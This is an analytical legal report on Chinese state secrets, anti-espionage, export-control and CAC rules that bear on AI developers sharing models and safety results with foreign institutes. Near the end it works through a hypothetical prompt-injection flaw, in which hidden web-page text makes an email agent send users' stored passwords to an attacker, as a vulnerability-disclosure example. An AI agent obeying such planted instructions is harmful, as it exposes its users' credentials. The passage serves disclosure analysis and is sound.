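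The revision added the part about other documents and data. Hogan Lovells' *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023) quotes it as covering "all documents, data, materials and articles concerning national security and interests", and notes that key terms are undefined. The word "illegally" should offer some protection. A company that shares its own test results without breaking any other rule has a good argument that it provided them legally, although it would be making that argument to the state security officers investigating it.

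For espionage that falls short of a crime, the National People's Congress allows state security officers to warn an individual, detain them for up to 15 days or fine them up to RMB 50,000 (about $7,000). The fine can be higher if the person made at least that much from the espionage.

The Criminal Law sets far harsher penalties. Article 111 covers anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally supplies state secrets or intelligence for an organisation or person outside China. Minor cases carry up to five years in prison, and the normal sentence is five to ten years. Especially serious cases carry up to life imprisonment, or death if the harm to the state is particularly grave.

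This article reaches much further than the classification system because it also covers "intelligence." In 2001, the Supreme People's Court defined intelligence as matters bearing on national security and interests that are not yet public, or that should not be made public under the relevant rules, whether or not an official has classified them. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, even before the 2023 revision people could be punished for supplying unmarked items if they knew or should have known that the information related to national security or interests.

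Since 2021, stealing, buying or illegally supplying trade secrets for a foreign body has been a separate offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. Rules in force since 1 June 2026 extend trade secret protection to data and algorithms, according to *Provisions for the Protection of Trade Secrets* (Mok, 2026). A company can still choose to disclose its own trade secrets, so the offence mainly threatens employees who share them without permission and companies that pass on a supplier's or client's information. No company can authorise itself to supply state secrets or intelligence. Officials also reportedly discussed in 2026 whether to make leaking AI technology a separate national security offence.

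### Four facts a safety partner might ask for

A foreign safety institute might ask a private developer how much computing power it used to train its newest model, how the unreleased model scored on tests of dangerous abilities, whether anyone has broken into the company's systems, and which government bodies use the model.

The amount of compute used to train a model is not a state secret if the company used its own chips or rented them commercially. No official has classified the figure, and if it is a trade secret, the company can choose to share it. DeepSeek published its figure for the V3 model, about 2.8 million GPU-hours, in a technical report in December 2024. The figure could be a state secret if a military or state laboratory supplied the computers, because it might reveal the capacity of a classified machine. A careful developer would also treat how it got the chips as a separate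 question, because officials might consider that a national security matter.

The legal status of dangerous-capability scores is uncertain. If the company ran the tests itself, nobody has classified the results, and the state secrets law gives it no clear reason to refuse to share them. But a score showing that an unreleased model can break into computer networks comes close to the court's definition of intelligence, because it clearly bears on national security and is not public.

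Recent official statements make the cautious reading more plausible. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, as Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. An official who thinks this about American models could easily decide that a Chinese model's hacking score is security information too. An overall score on a public benchmark is much safer to share than a list of Chinese systems that the model broke into. If the Ministry of State Security or a state laboratory helped run the tests, its part of the results could have been secret from the start.

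Whether information about a security breach is secret can also be uncertain, and the answer can change within days. If someone steals model weights from a company's commercial servers, the company's own knowledge of the theft isn't a state secret. If the thief also took files from a classified project, those files are clearly state secrets, and the company should assume that the details of the leak are too. Once the police or state security officers investigate, what they tell the company may be secret, because investigations are one of the law's seven fields. The Anti-Espionage Law also requires people and companies to keep any counter-espionage work secrets they learn. A company might therefore be free to tell its foreign partner that someone stole a model, but not to pass on what investigators later tell it about who did it.

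Government use is the most clearly covered of the four, at least for some clients. If the army or an intelligence agency uses the model on a classified project, the company can't disclose the details, and the existence of the contract may be secret as well. For an ordinary city government, the details are more likely to be work secrets, and the company should ask the client before sharing them. Uses that have been made public aren't secret, so if a city has announced that its residents' hotline runs on the model, the developer can repeat that to anyone.

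### Does more precise classification help?

The government presents the 2024 revision as a way to classify less and do it more accurately. During the drafting, some lawmakers and local representatives warned against classifying too much, and the legislature added a requirement that the catalogues be necessary and reasonable. Agencies must now review their secrets every year. They can also mark the secret parts of a document, so that one sensitive sentence doesn't make the whole document secret. The 2025 provisions call for classification to be minimal and precise, and officials who classify too much can face discipline if the consequences are serious.

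Officials from the justice ministry and the secrecy administration also said that leaks and thefts had become more varied and harder to spot as secrets moved onto networks, according to China Daily's *New regulations to help protect State secrets* (2024). The foreign law firm Baker McKenzie argues in *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024) that the revised secrets law makes the scope of secrecy more certain. Global Law Office's *Message From The Revisions To The Law On Guarding State Secrets* (2024) argues that most foreign-invested companies aren't among the "entities" on which the law places its main duties.

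These improvements help an official deciding whether to classify a document much more than they help a developer deciding whether to answer a foreign researcher's email. An agency or contractor that is unsure whether something is secret can propose a level and send it to the secrecy administration, which has 10 working days to decide. The law doesn't offer this procedure to a company that handles no secrets, although that company may most need confirmation that its test results are safe to share.

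A ruling can also come after the disclosure. In a leak case, investigators ask the secrecy administration or its provincial office to determine whether the information was a state secret or intelligence. The office they ask normally has 30 days to answer and can extend this by another 30. A developer may therefore have to guess whether information is secret before sending it in an email.

The critics are right that vagueness deters lawful exchange, though the government is also right that classification has become more precise. The deterrent comes mostly from the term "intelligence" and the Anti-Espionage Law, which the classification reforms didn't narrow. Secrecy officials have also promoted a broad view of secrecy in their publicity. In an article for National Security Education Day in April 2026, *保守国家秘密,没有“局外人”* ("In guarding state secrets, there are no outsiders"), Ren Kai argued that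 secrecy work must reach wherever national security reaches. Chen Yixin's list of AI risks now ranges from political rumours to automated hacking.

Official warnings about AI have so far concerned dangers other than sharing safety results with foreign partners. In June 2026, the Ministry of State Security cautioned developers about grey-market services that relay their requests to foreign models, citing privacy breaches and illicit data trading, according to Jiang (2026) in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*. An engineer who pastes confidential code into such a service could expose it to strangers. In September, the ministry warned that AI could be used to spy on China, according to Cowhig (2026) in *2026*. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that Minister Chen called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks.

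There is also no publicly known case of China prosecuting an AI developer or researcher for giving such results to a foreign safety body. That is only mildly reassuring, because Chinese courts hear state secrets cases in closed session, and few developers have shared enough with foreign testers to show how the law would be applied.

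## Which AI technologies need permission to leave China?

Most AI technology can leave China without a licence. The exceptions are listed in China's export catalogue, which has restricted recommendation algorithms and some speech technology since 2020. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding the largest and highest-ranked AI models, among other things. The proposal is still a draft, but companies already have to register with MOFCOM before they export anything the draft covers.

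### What is a technology export?

The Foreign Trade Law lets MOFCOM, working with other ministries, list technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The State Council's regulations on technology imports and exports, first issued in 2001, define exporting technology as moving it from inside China to outside through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. Examples include selling or licensing a patent, passing on technical secrets, and providing technical services.

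Sending model weights from a Beijing company to London would easily fit this definition. So might a week of video calls in which the company's engineers taught foreigners how to train the model, even if they never sent a file. The definition doesn't mention payment, so giving technology to a safety institute for free could count too.

Companies can't export a prohibited technology at all. They can export an unlisted one freely, though they have to register the contract. For a restricted technology, they need a licence, which works like this:

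1. The company applies to its provincial commerce department, describing the technology and the proposed export.
2. Commerce officials review the effect on trade, and science officials review the technology, including any danger to national security. They have 30 working days.
3. If they agree, the company receives a letter of intent, valid for three years. Only then may it hold substantive negotiations with the foreign side and sign a contract.
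4. The company submits the signed contract, and officials have another 15 working days to decide on the licence. The contract takes effect when they issue it.

The official steps alone can therefore take 45 working days, or about nine weeks. Moonshot left 11 days between putting Kimi K3 online and publishing the weights. The order of the steps also complicates safety testing. A foreign institute would normally want to settle what it will receive and how to protect it before anyone files paperwork, but a Chinese company needs the letter of intent before it can negotiate seriously.

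China runs a separate system for dual-use items, meaning goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. It is based on the Export Control Law and the State Council's dual-use regulations, which MOFCOM and the customs administration cited when they issued the 2026 list of items that need dual-use licences. Restrictions under this system depend much more on who receives an item and how they will use it than restrictions under the technology export rules do. In February 2026, for example, MOFCOM barred exporters from sending dual-use items to 20 named Japanese entities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control order including 20 Japanese entities*. The dual-use system also covers Chinese companies that provide controlled items to foreigners even if nothing crosses the border, whereas the technology export rules require a transfer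 out of the country.

The export catalogue lists technologies and doesn't name foreign buyers. A restricted algorithm needs a licence whether it is going to a friendly university or a rival's laboratory, although officials can consider the recipient when reviewing the application.

### TikTok and the older AI entries

The catalogue's coverage of AI became politically important in August 2020. President Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and several American companies were bidding for it. On 28 August, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008. They restricted several technologies, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis, which is central to TikTok, and AI interfaces that use speech recognition.

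The ministries didn't mention TikTok, but the next day Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Xinhua that ByteDance should study the new list and consider whether to pause its negotiations. ByteDance said it would follow the rules and applied for an export licence within a month. Beijing could now block the export of TikTok's algorithm even if Washington ordered ByteDance to sell the business.

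MOFCOM said again in March 2023 that a sale would involve exporting technology and need Chinese approval. In September 2025, Chinese and American negotiators announced a framework for a deal. Chinese officials said that it involved licensing the algorithm and that Beijing would review the technology export under Chinese law. The deal closed in January 2026, leaving ByteDance with a minority stake in a new American joint venture.

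The revisions in between mattered less for AI. In December 2023 the ministries cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, removing 34, adding four and amending 37. The new entries included laser sensing systems and human gene editing, but not large language models, even though ChatGPT had come out a year earlier. In July 2025 the ministries restricted a technology for making battery cathode materials, amended an entry on metals such as lithium, and removed three others. Chinese developers therefore published their model weights during the first years of the large-model boom without any catalogue entry written specifically for large models.

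### The talks of June and July 2026

That began to change in June 2026, when MOFCOM started its private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about limiting foreign access to China's best models. *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, a summary from that summer by the industry newsletter Gradient Flow, says the talks covered both open and closed models. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. One proposal came from a roundtable of legal scholars and had no official standing. Officials had not made any decisions at that point.

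Reuters first reported the story on 7 July. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, compared the idea with US controls on Anthropic's latest models. The Commerce Department imposed those controls in early June because of the models' hacking abilities and lifted them before the brief appeared. In FDD's view, Beijing wants to spread Chinese models around the world through its open-source strategy but is concerned about the dangers of the more advanced ones. Li's *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (2026), an article for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, said that by late July the options under discussion reportedly included controls on model weights, training data and chip designs.

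In October MOFCOM's spokesperson confirmed part of this, saying that the ministries had consulted research institutes and industry bodies before drafting the new entries and had listened to the views of major companies. The spokesperson didn't name the companies or say what they had asked for. But the draft is much closer to the milder options than to a ban on exporting advanced models, so the companies' lobbying may have worked.

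### What would Announcement No. 48 add?

MOFCOM issued Announcement No. 48 (2026) jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology on 16 October. It contains a draft revision of the catalogue and a registration requirement that took effect the same day. The draft would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the export of the other 26. The ministries invited comments until 15 November.

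#### Large models

A large model would fall into the restricted group if it met any one of three tests:

- its training used 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros);
- it has 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks among the top ten models in the world.

The tests would cover quite different models. Engineers usually estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters the model uses per token (a word or piece of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

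V3 needed so little compute because it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only a small part of the model for each token. Many leading Chinese models share this design, so they can have a very large number of parameters and still use far fewer than 10^26 operations in training. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters that used 60 billion of them at a time would have to train on about 278 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold, nearly 19 times as many as V3. The parameter test would cover such a model regardless of how much compute its training used, as long as officials count all of its parameters.

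DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro is below the size threshold, with 1.6 trillion parameters according to a June 2026 report by the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji. Unless its training used far more compute than V3's, it would qualify only if it ranked in the top ten.

The ranking test is the hardest to apply. A model's rank depends on which leaderboard is used, and the model can fall out of the top ten because competitors released something better. An unreleased model has no public ranking, so its developer would have to guess from internal tests. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) nevertheless describes the proposed restrictions as more clearly defined than earlier ones, which is fair for the two numerical tests.

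#### Models trained on sensitive data

The draft would prohibit the export of models of any size trained on core data. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes researcher Zhao Qiuyan as saying that "core" large models fall into the prohibited category and "important" ones into the restricted one. Models trained on important data would therefore seem to need a licence.

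The ban on core data should make little difference to most chatbot companies, because they can't lawfully obtain such data without noticing. Important data is a bigger problem, because a developer may have trained on text that officials had not yet designated as important. If officials designate it later, the developer can delete the text from a database but can't easily remove what a model has learned from it. The draft could also treat two technically identical models differently because one developer had worked with a power company's records.

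#### Agents and cyber tools

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as operating a computer. The proposed ban covers high-performance agents designed specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site. An ordinary coding or shopping agent wouldn't meet that description, even if a ministry bought it.

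The ministries would also prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. They would restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities, so a company would need a licence for these. MOFCOM's stated reason is that criminals or other hostile groups could use malicious-code technology to attack infrastructure, military and government systems, or to get around national defences.

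These entries matter to safety testers because they involve the abilities testers want to measure. If a Chinese developer built an automated tool to check how well its model finds software flaws, the tool itself might need an export licence. It is less clear whether a general model that can write good malware would count as prohibited malicious-code technology. If it did, officials could ban exports of almost any strong coding model, which would be hard to reconcile with MOFCOM's promises about open-source releases. The narrower reading, which covers only technology built to create malicious code, makes more sense.

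Other entries cover AI hardware and older kinds of AI. Global Times lists voiceprint recognition, three-dimensional flash memory and the design of chips with stacked components among the proposed restrictions. The table below shows the AI entries most relevant to developers.

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Models trained on core data | Prohibited |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
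| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited |
| Large models that meet the compute, size or ranking test | Restricted |
| Models trained on important data | Apparently restricted |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |

### Registration is already compulsory

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register on MOFCOM's online system. The duty applies in four situations:

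1. transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling intellectual property;
2. licensing technology from China for use abroad;
3. a change in the technology's owner or actual controller to a foreign entity;
4. any other case in which MOFCOM tells a company to register.

A company can trigger the third without sending any files. If a foreign buyer takes control of a Chinese start-up that owns a listed technology, as Meta tried to do with Manus, the start-up has to register. The fourth lets MOFCOM require registration for transactions the others don't cover. The ministry can do this by notice, so other companies may never find out.

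The exporter has to give basic details about itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the deal's expected value. It can put several technologies for the same recipient on one form, but otherwise has to file each one separately. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October also need registration. A developer partway through sending a foreign partner its training methods would have to stop and file.

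The announcement requires registration, not a licence, and sets no test that an exporter must pass and no deadline for officials to respond. The duty covers the whole draft list, so for now the announcement requires only registration even for technologies that the ministries want to ban. Other laws, such as those on state secrets and dual-use items, still apply. In practice, few companies would expect to register the export of an AI malware generator without officials following up. MOFCOM's spokesperson said that registration was meant to show the ministry what companies wanted to export and to prevent potential risks, which implies that officials will do more than record the registrations.

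Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They can ask either ministry for help, and a cautious company probably will. Officials can then give informal advice that outsiders cannot see.

MOFCOM cites Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as the basis for the registration duty and says it received approval, but does not say from whom. The duty therefore has its own legal basis, although its list of technologies comes from a document that the ministries may still change.

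### What stays outside the controls?

According to Xinhua's account of MOFCOM's explanation, the ministry's basic test is whether a restricted technology leaves China. Foreigners' online use of a restricted model isn't an export, because the weights stay on the company's servers. A lightweight version that runs on the user's own device is also exempt.

Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export. For example, a company may serve European customers online from a data centre in Frankfurt or Singapore to make the model respond faster. It would need permission to copy the weights to the data centre, even though the customers' use would be exempt. MOFCOM plans to license such exports automatically when the risks are manageable, for instance when the company uses its own cloud abroad.

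In Chinese trade law, an automatic licence is mainly a way for the government to monitor trade, and officials normally grant it to anyone who files a proper application. MOFCOM says these exports could leave more or less as soon as the company reports them. It would offer the same treatment for:

- releasing AI technology as open source;
- building and running a company's own computing centres abroad;
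- having chips manufactured abroad;
- joint research and development that uses foreign resources;
- taking part in international standard-setting.

The spokesperson also promised extra help for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Companies would therefore find it easier to work with some foreign partners than others, even though the catalogue names no countries.

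The controls do not cover technology that is already public. The announcement gives open-source release and academic publication as examples of how technology can become public. A company can therefore send a foreign laboratory a published paper or a copy of weights that anyone can download. The exemption covers only what has been disclosed, so if a paper describes a training method in general terms, the unpublished code and settings that make it work may still need a licence.

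### Is a first release of weights covered?

Releasing a model's weights for the first time appears to need a licence. The exclusion for public technology covers only technology that has already become public, so it applies to weights a company has published but not to weights that only the company holds. MOFCOM also lists open-source release among the exports that will get automatic licences, which it would have no reason to do if release needed no licence.

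The present registration rule is less explicit, because none of its triggers mentions publishing weights. But an open-source licence gives people abroad permission to use the technology, which fits the second trigger. MiniMax read the rule this way, telling the Hong Kong stock exchange in October that it had completed the registration it needed to open-source some of its models and license them overseas, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026).

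A developer should therefore register before releasing the weights of a listed model. If the draft takes effect unchanged, the developer will need an automatic licence instead. A smaller model that meets none of the tests needs neither registration nor a licence, provided its developer didn't train it on sensitive data.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. For an open model, the last chokepoint comes just before release. Automatic licensing would involve MOFCOM at that point, but mostly as an observer. If the ministry believed a model was too dangerous to publish, it would have to use another power to stop the release or speak privately with the company.

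### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the size threshold, which would make it a restricted model regardless of its training compute or world ranking. But its weights and the methods in its technical report were public before the announcement, so Moonshot can give them to anyone without registering.

That doesn't cover everything Moonshot knows about Kimi K3. Safety testers sometimes ask for a version of a model without its trained refusals, to see what a malicious user could do with it. If Moonshot made such a version and never published it, the weights would be new and private. The same is true of unpublished training code. Moonshot would be wise to register before sending either abroad.

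Suppose Moonshot has an unreleased successor with 3 trillion parameters, and Britain's AI Security Institute wants to test it. Assume that Moonshot used no core or important data to train it and that no other law prevents the test.

| What Moonshot does | Today | If the draft takes effect unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the institute online access to servers in China | No registration, on MOFCOM's reasoning | Outside the controls |
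| Installs the model on its own servers in Britain | Registration is the safe course | Export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Registration | Automatic licence |
| Sends the weights only to the institute | Registration | Ordinary licence, unless officials accept it as joint research |
| Explains unpublished training methods | Registration if the methods are on the list | Ordinary licence if the methods are on the list |

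The institute should ask for online access. Testers couldn't inspect the model's internal workings or retrain it, which would rule out some tests, but they could still measure how well it answers dangerous questions or breaks into practice networks. MOFCOM's explanation of online access describes how the finished catalogue will work, and the interim rules don't repeat it. Still, it would be strange for the ministry to require registration now for something it has promised to exempt later.

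The draft looks least sensible in its treatment of private transfers of weights. Moonshot could get an automatic licence to release the weights to anyone, including criminals and foreign armies, but might have to go through the full nine-week procedure to give them to a single government institute that promised to keep them safe. It could be quicker for Moonshot to publish first and let the institute download the model, which would defeat the purpose of testing before release.

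Moonshot could argue that the test is joint research using foreign resources, since the institute would bring its own staff and computers. The argument is stronger if the two sides design the experiments together and share the results than if the institute only tests a product and writes a report. MOFCOM could fix the problem by adding safety testing to its list of exports that get automatic licences.

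### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

The system's first known users were DeepSeek and MiniMax. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian reported that both had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax confirmed its registration the next day in its notice to the stock exchange. The evidence for DeepSeek's registration is Yuyuan Tantian's report.

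MiniMax's registration covers some models it had recently released and some it expected to release, which suggests that a company can register a model before making it public. MiniMax's reason for registering models that were already out is less clear. Perhaps it hadn't published their weights, or its overseas licences included technology that wasn't in the public versions. It may also have registered them as a precaution, since registration is a small burden and a listed company needs to reassure its investors.

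At least some in the industry welcomed the registrations. Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) quotes an unnamed brokerage analyst who thought they made it clearer how general-purpose open models could go abroad, and that foreign customers worried about compliance would trust Chinese models more. The founder of an AI start-up told the same reporters that smaller companies used to have to judge the limits for themselves, and had held back overseas business to avoid risk.

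The government quickly cleared two well-known companies in these early cases, but that is much weaker evidence of how it would treat an unusual request. Both companies were publishing models and selling them abroad, which MOFCOM says it wants to encourage. Neither is known to have registered the transfer of an unreleased model to a foreign government.

### Is the revision routine?

MOFCOM describes the revision as ordinary trade management. Its spokesperson said that the two ministries had added and removed items many times since 2001, and that the latest changes were not aimed at any country, region or company. The spokesperson also said that other major economies control exports in these fields, and that the ministries will remove technologies that are no longer advanced. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quotes the ministry's assurance that "the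 vast majority" of AI technologies "will remain freely exportable".

Lawyers and academics in the state press agree. Ren Qing, a partner at Global Law Office in Beijing, told China Daily that the additions are limited to core, foundational and advanced technologies and won't unduly disrupt cooperation with other countries. According to Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian pointed out that MOFCOM's explanation spent more space on what it would leave alone than on what it would control.

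Commentators abroad have been more sceptical. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) presents the draft as China's response to the American controls on advanced chips that took effect in October 2022. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that foreign companies could find it harder to get important technologies. *China won't stop its AI from going global* reports that others worry the rules will hold back Chinese AI companies just as developers worldwide are turning to their models as a cheaper alternative to American ones. Before the draft came out, Gradient Flow didn't expect Chinese open models to disappear but advised readers to stop taking future releases for granted.

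The ministry is partly right about the procedure. It has revised the catalogue regularly and asked for comments on earlier drafts. But the drafts that led to the 2023 and 2025 revisions imposed no registration duty while the ministries considered the comments, whereas this time companies had to comply on the day of publication.

The claim that the revision targets nobody is also not entirely convincing. Cui Fan, the professor who advised ByteDance to reconsider in 2020, told Global Times that some countries restrict China's research while pressing it to hand over technology, and that updating the catalogue can stop them from "cherry-picking" its best work. That motive is reasonable, and the United States has acted on similar ones, but it makes the revision a response to foreign rivals rather than a routine update.

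Safety and competition also call for different rules, and the draft mixes them. MOFCOM's security argument is strong for malicious-code generators, which are dangerous whoever makes them. It is weaker for a global top-ten ranking, because a ranking compares a model with its rivals and doesn't measure how much harm it could do. As models improve, next year's eleventh-best model may be better at hacking than this year's best, yet it could be exempt. The promise to lift restrictions on technologies that are no longer advanced has the same flaw, because an old model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a newer one overtakes it.

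The ministry could reply that new dangers appear first in the leading models, before anyone has prepared defences, and that a fixed technical threshold would soon be out of date. Both points have some merit, but they would justify reviewing new models carefully before release, and the draft offers automatic licences at that stage.

Comments closed on 15 November 2026, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. If they have not, the large-model tests could still change, and companies still have to register until the new catalogue takes effect, which is the only end date the announcement sets. That could be a long wait, since the ministries took nearly a year after publishing a draft to finish the 2023 revision, and about six months to finish the 2025 one.

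## What must companies tell the CAC, and what may they tell foreigners?

A Chinese developer that sends no data or weights abroad still has to tell its government a good deal about its models. The CAC reviews a public chatbot's safety tests before launch. Companies must report serious security incidents within hours and flaws in their software within two days. The rules also limit what they can tell foreigners about a flaw that isn't yet public. A developer can still cooperate with foreigners on safety, but the Chinese authorities will often learn of a problem early.

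### Getting a chatbot approved

The CAC's strongest leverage over developers is its power to block launches. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers nearly every chatbot open to the Chinese public. Officials call the process "filing", but it works much like licensing because a company can't launch until the CAC accepts the file.

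Along with its application form, the company gives its provincial CAC office:

- a report on its own security assessment;
- the rules its staff followed when labelling training data;
- its list of blocked keywords;
- its test questions;
- the agreement that users will accept.

The provincial office tests the model and sends the file to the central CAC. An app that only calls a model already on file goes through a simpler local registration.

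The tests mostly cover what the chatbot says. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, which a national standard later built on, lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions and must test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The document mentions AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps make biological weapons as longer-term concerns, but sets no pass mark for them.

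So British testers would probably learn little from the CAC's file on a model like Kimi about how well it can hack. The keyword list would reveal quite a lot about Chinese censorship, which is a good reason for a company not to share it.

The measures don't apply to a developer that isn't offering the model to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore let a foreign laboratory test an unreleased model without filing it first.

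The CAC's powers continue after launch. Providers must report anyone who uses their service to break the law. During an inspection, providers must explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work, and provide whatever technical help officials need. The CAC can suspend a service if violations are serious or the company refuses to correct them.

The CAC used several of these powers in 2026. In April it acted against three ByteDance products for failing to label AI-generated content properly, citing the generative AI measures among other rules, according to TechNode (2026). Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) reported that officials summoned, warned and penalised those responsible, but gave no details of the penalties. Two days later, the CAC announced a wider investigation of AI services. Digital Policy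 Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) lists Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu (MiniMax's Chinese company) and DeepSeek among the companies in the first results, published on 6 July.

The CAC's review may give it influence over what a company does abroad, because the measures set no deadline for approving a model. A company whose new model was delayed by three months would find it hard to prove that the delay had anything to do with a meeting in London. Companies can see this risk for themselves, so the CAC may never need to make a threat. Nothing in the measures tells officials to consider a developer's foreign contacts when they review a file, and there is no publicly known case of the CAC rejecting a model because of them.

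### Four hours to report an incident

The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They sort incidents into four grades and require companies to report all but the lowest. For example, companies must report an incident that leaks the personal information of more than a million people or causes a direct loss of more than RMB 5 million (about $700,000).

An ordinary company must report to its provincial CAC office within four hours of learning of an incident. An operator of critical infrastructure must tell its sector's regulator and the police within one hour. If the incident is in one of the top two grades, the provincial office then has an hour to inform the central CAC.

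The first report covers what happened, when, how bad it is and what the company has done about it. Where possible, it also covers the likely cause, the attacker's route and any flaws the attacker used. The company can send missing details later, since four hours is too short to investigate a break-in properly. It must send a final report within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

The measures don't stop a company from telling foreign partners about an incident. If someone steals an unreleased model, its developer can warn other laboratories, provided the warning reveals no state secrets and breaks no other rule. Still, few companies would want the CAC to find out that they had told foreign partners first.

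These are cybersecurity rules, so they wouldn't cover many of the events AI safety researchers care about. If a model deceives its testers in a closed laboratory or turns out to be good at designing toxins, the incident measures don't require the developer to tell the CAC, because nobody has broken into a network or leaked any data.

### Software flaws go to the ministry

In 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the CAC and the police ministry jointly issued separate rules for software flaws. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must immediately check it and start on a fix, and must report it to MIIT's online platform within two days. The report gives the product's name and version and describes the flaw's technical features, the harm it could do and how widely that harm could spread. MIIT shares these reports with the police ministry's cybersecurity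 centre and the national computer emergency response team.

The rules also bar anyone who finds and publishes security flaws from sharing undisclosed ones with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in an American company's software can therefore tell that company, but not a British government institute.

It is less clear whether this ban covers a private email about a company's own product. The ban appears in an article on publishing flaws through platforms, the media, conferences and competitions, so a lawyer could argue that it binds only people who publish. Few companies are likely to rely on that argument, because the wording covers any "undisclosed" flaw.

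The government aims to get flaws fixed quickly and to stop people from hoarding or selling them. Critics object that the state learns about flaws while they can still be used for spying. *Sleight of Hand*, an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso (2023), traced a route by which reports to MIIT could reach the Ministry of State Security, which also runs hacking operations. Other governments demand early reports too. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to report a flaw, but only if attackers are already exploiting it. China's duty also covers flaws that nobody has used yet, which are the most valuable to a spy.

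Following the text of the rules may not be enough to protect a company. In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in software around the world, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American body that maintains it. The rules allowed that, but the company didn't promptly tell MIIT, which suspended it as a partner in its threat-sharing platform for six months. The rules only encourage people to report flaws in other suppliers' products to the authorities, though Alibaba may have had a duty to report if its own products contained the tool.

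### A flaw in an agent used abroad

Suppose a Shanghai company sells an AI agent that reads email and fills in web forms, and 300 foreign firms use it. At nine on Monday morning, the company's engineers discover that hidden text on a web page can make the agent send a user's stored passwords to an attacker. Nobody seems to have exploited the flaw yet.

The 2021 rules cover hardware and software but don't mention AI models. A flaw that lets outsiders steal passwords through an AI agent very probably counts as a software flaw that must be reported. A trick that only makes a chatbot swear probably doesn't, because developers would otherwise have to file reports constantly.

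The company would have to work through the following list.

| Whom | When | What the rules allow or require |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a faulty component, including a foreign one | Immediately | Must tell, if the flaw comes from that component |
| The responsible authority | Within 24 hours | Must tell, if the flaw endangers national security or the public interest |
| MIIT | Within two days, so by Wednesday morning | Must tell |
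| Customers in China and abroad | Promptly | Must explain the risk and the remedy if they need to act |
| Provincial CAC office | Within four hours of learning of an incident | Must tell, if an attack is serious enough |
| Foreign laboratories and institutes that don't use the agent | After public disclosure | May tell; earlier disclosure is risky |
| The public | Once a fix is ready | May tell; going earlier requires an assessment by MIIT and the police ministry |

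The 24-hour deadline comes from the State Council's 2024 regulation on network data and could easily apply here if a power company or ministry uses the agent.

The company must warn foreign customers as well as Chinese ones, and it doesn't have to wait for MIIT's permission. It can tell all 300 firms on Monday to switch off the form-filling feature. It should leave out a working demonstration of the attack, because customers don't need one to protect themselves and the rules ban publishing tools made for exploiting flaws. The export controls on AI cyber tools could also apply to one.

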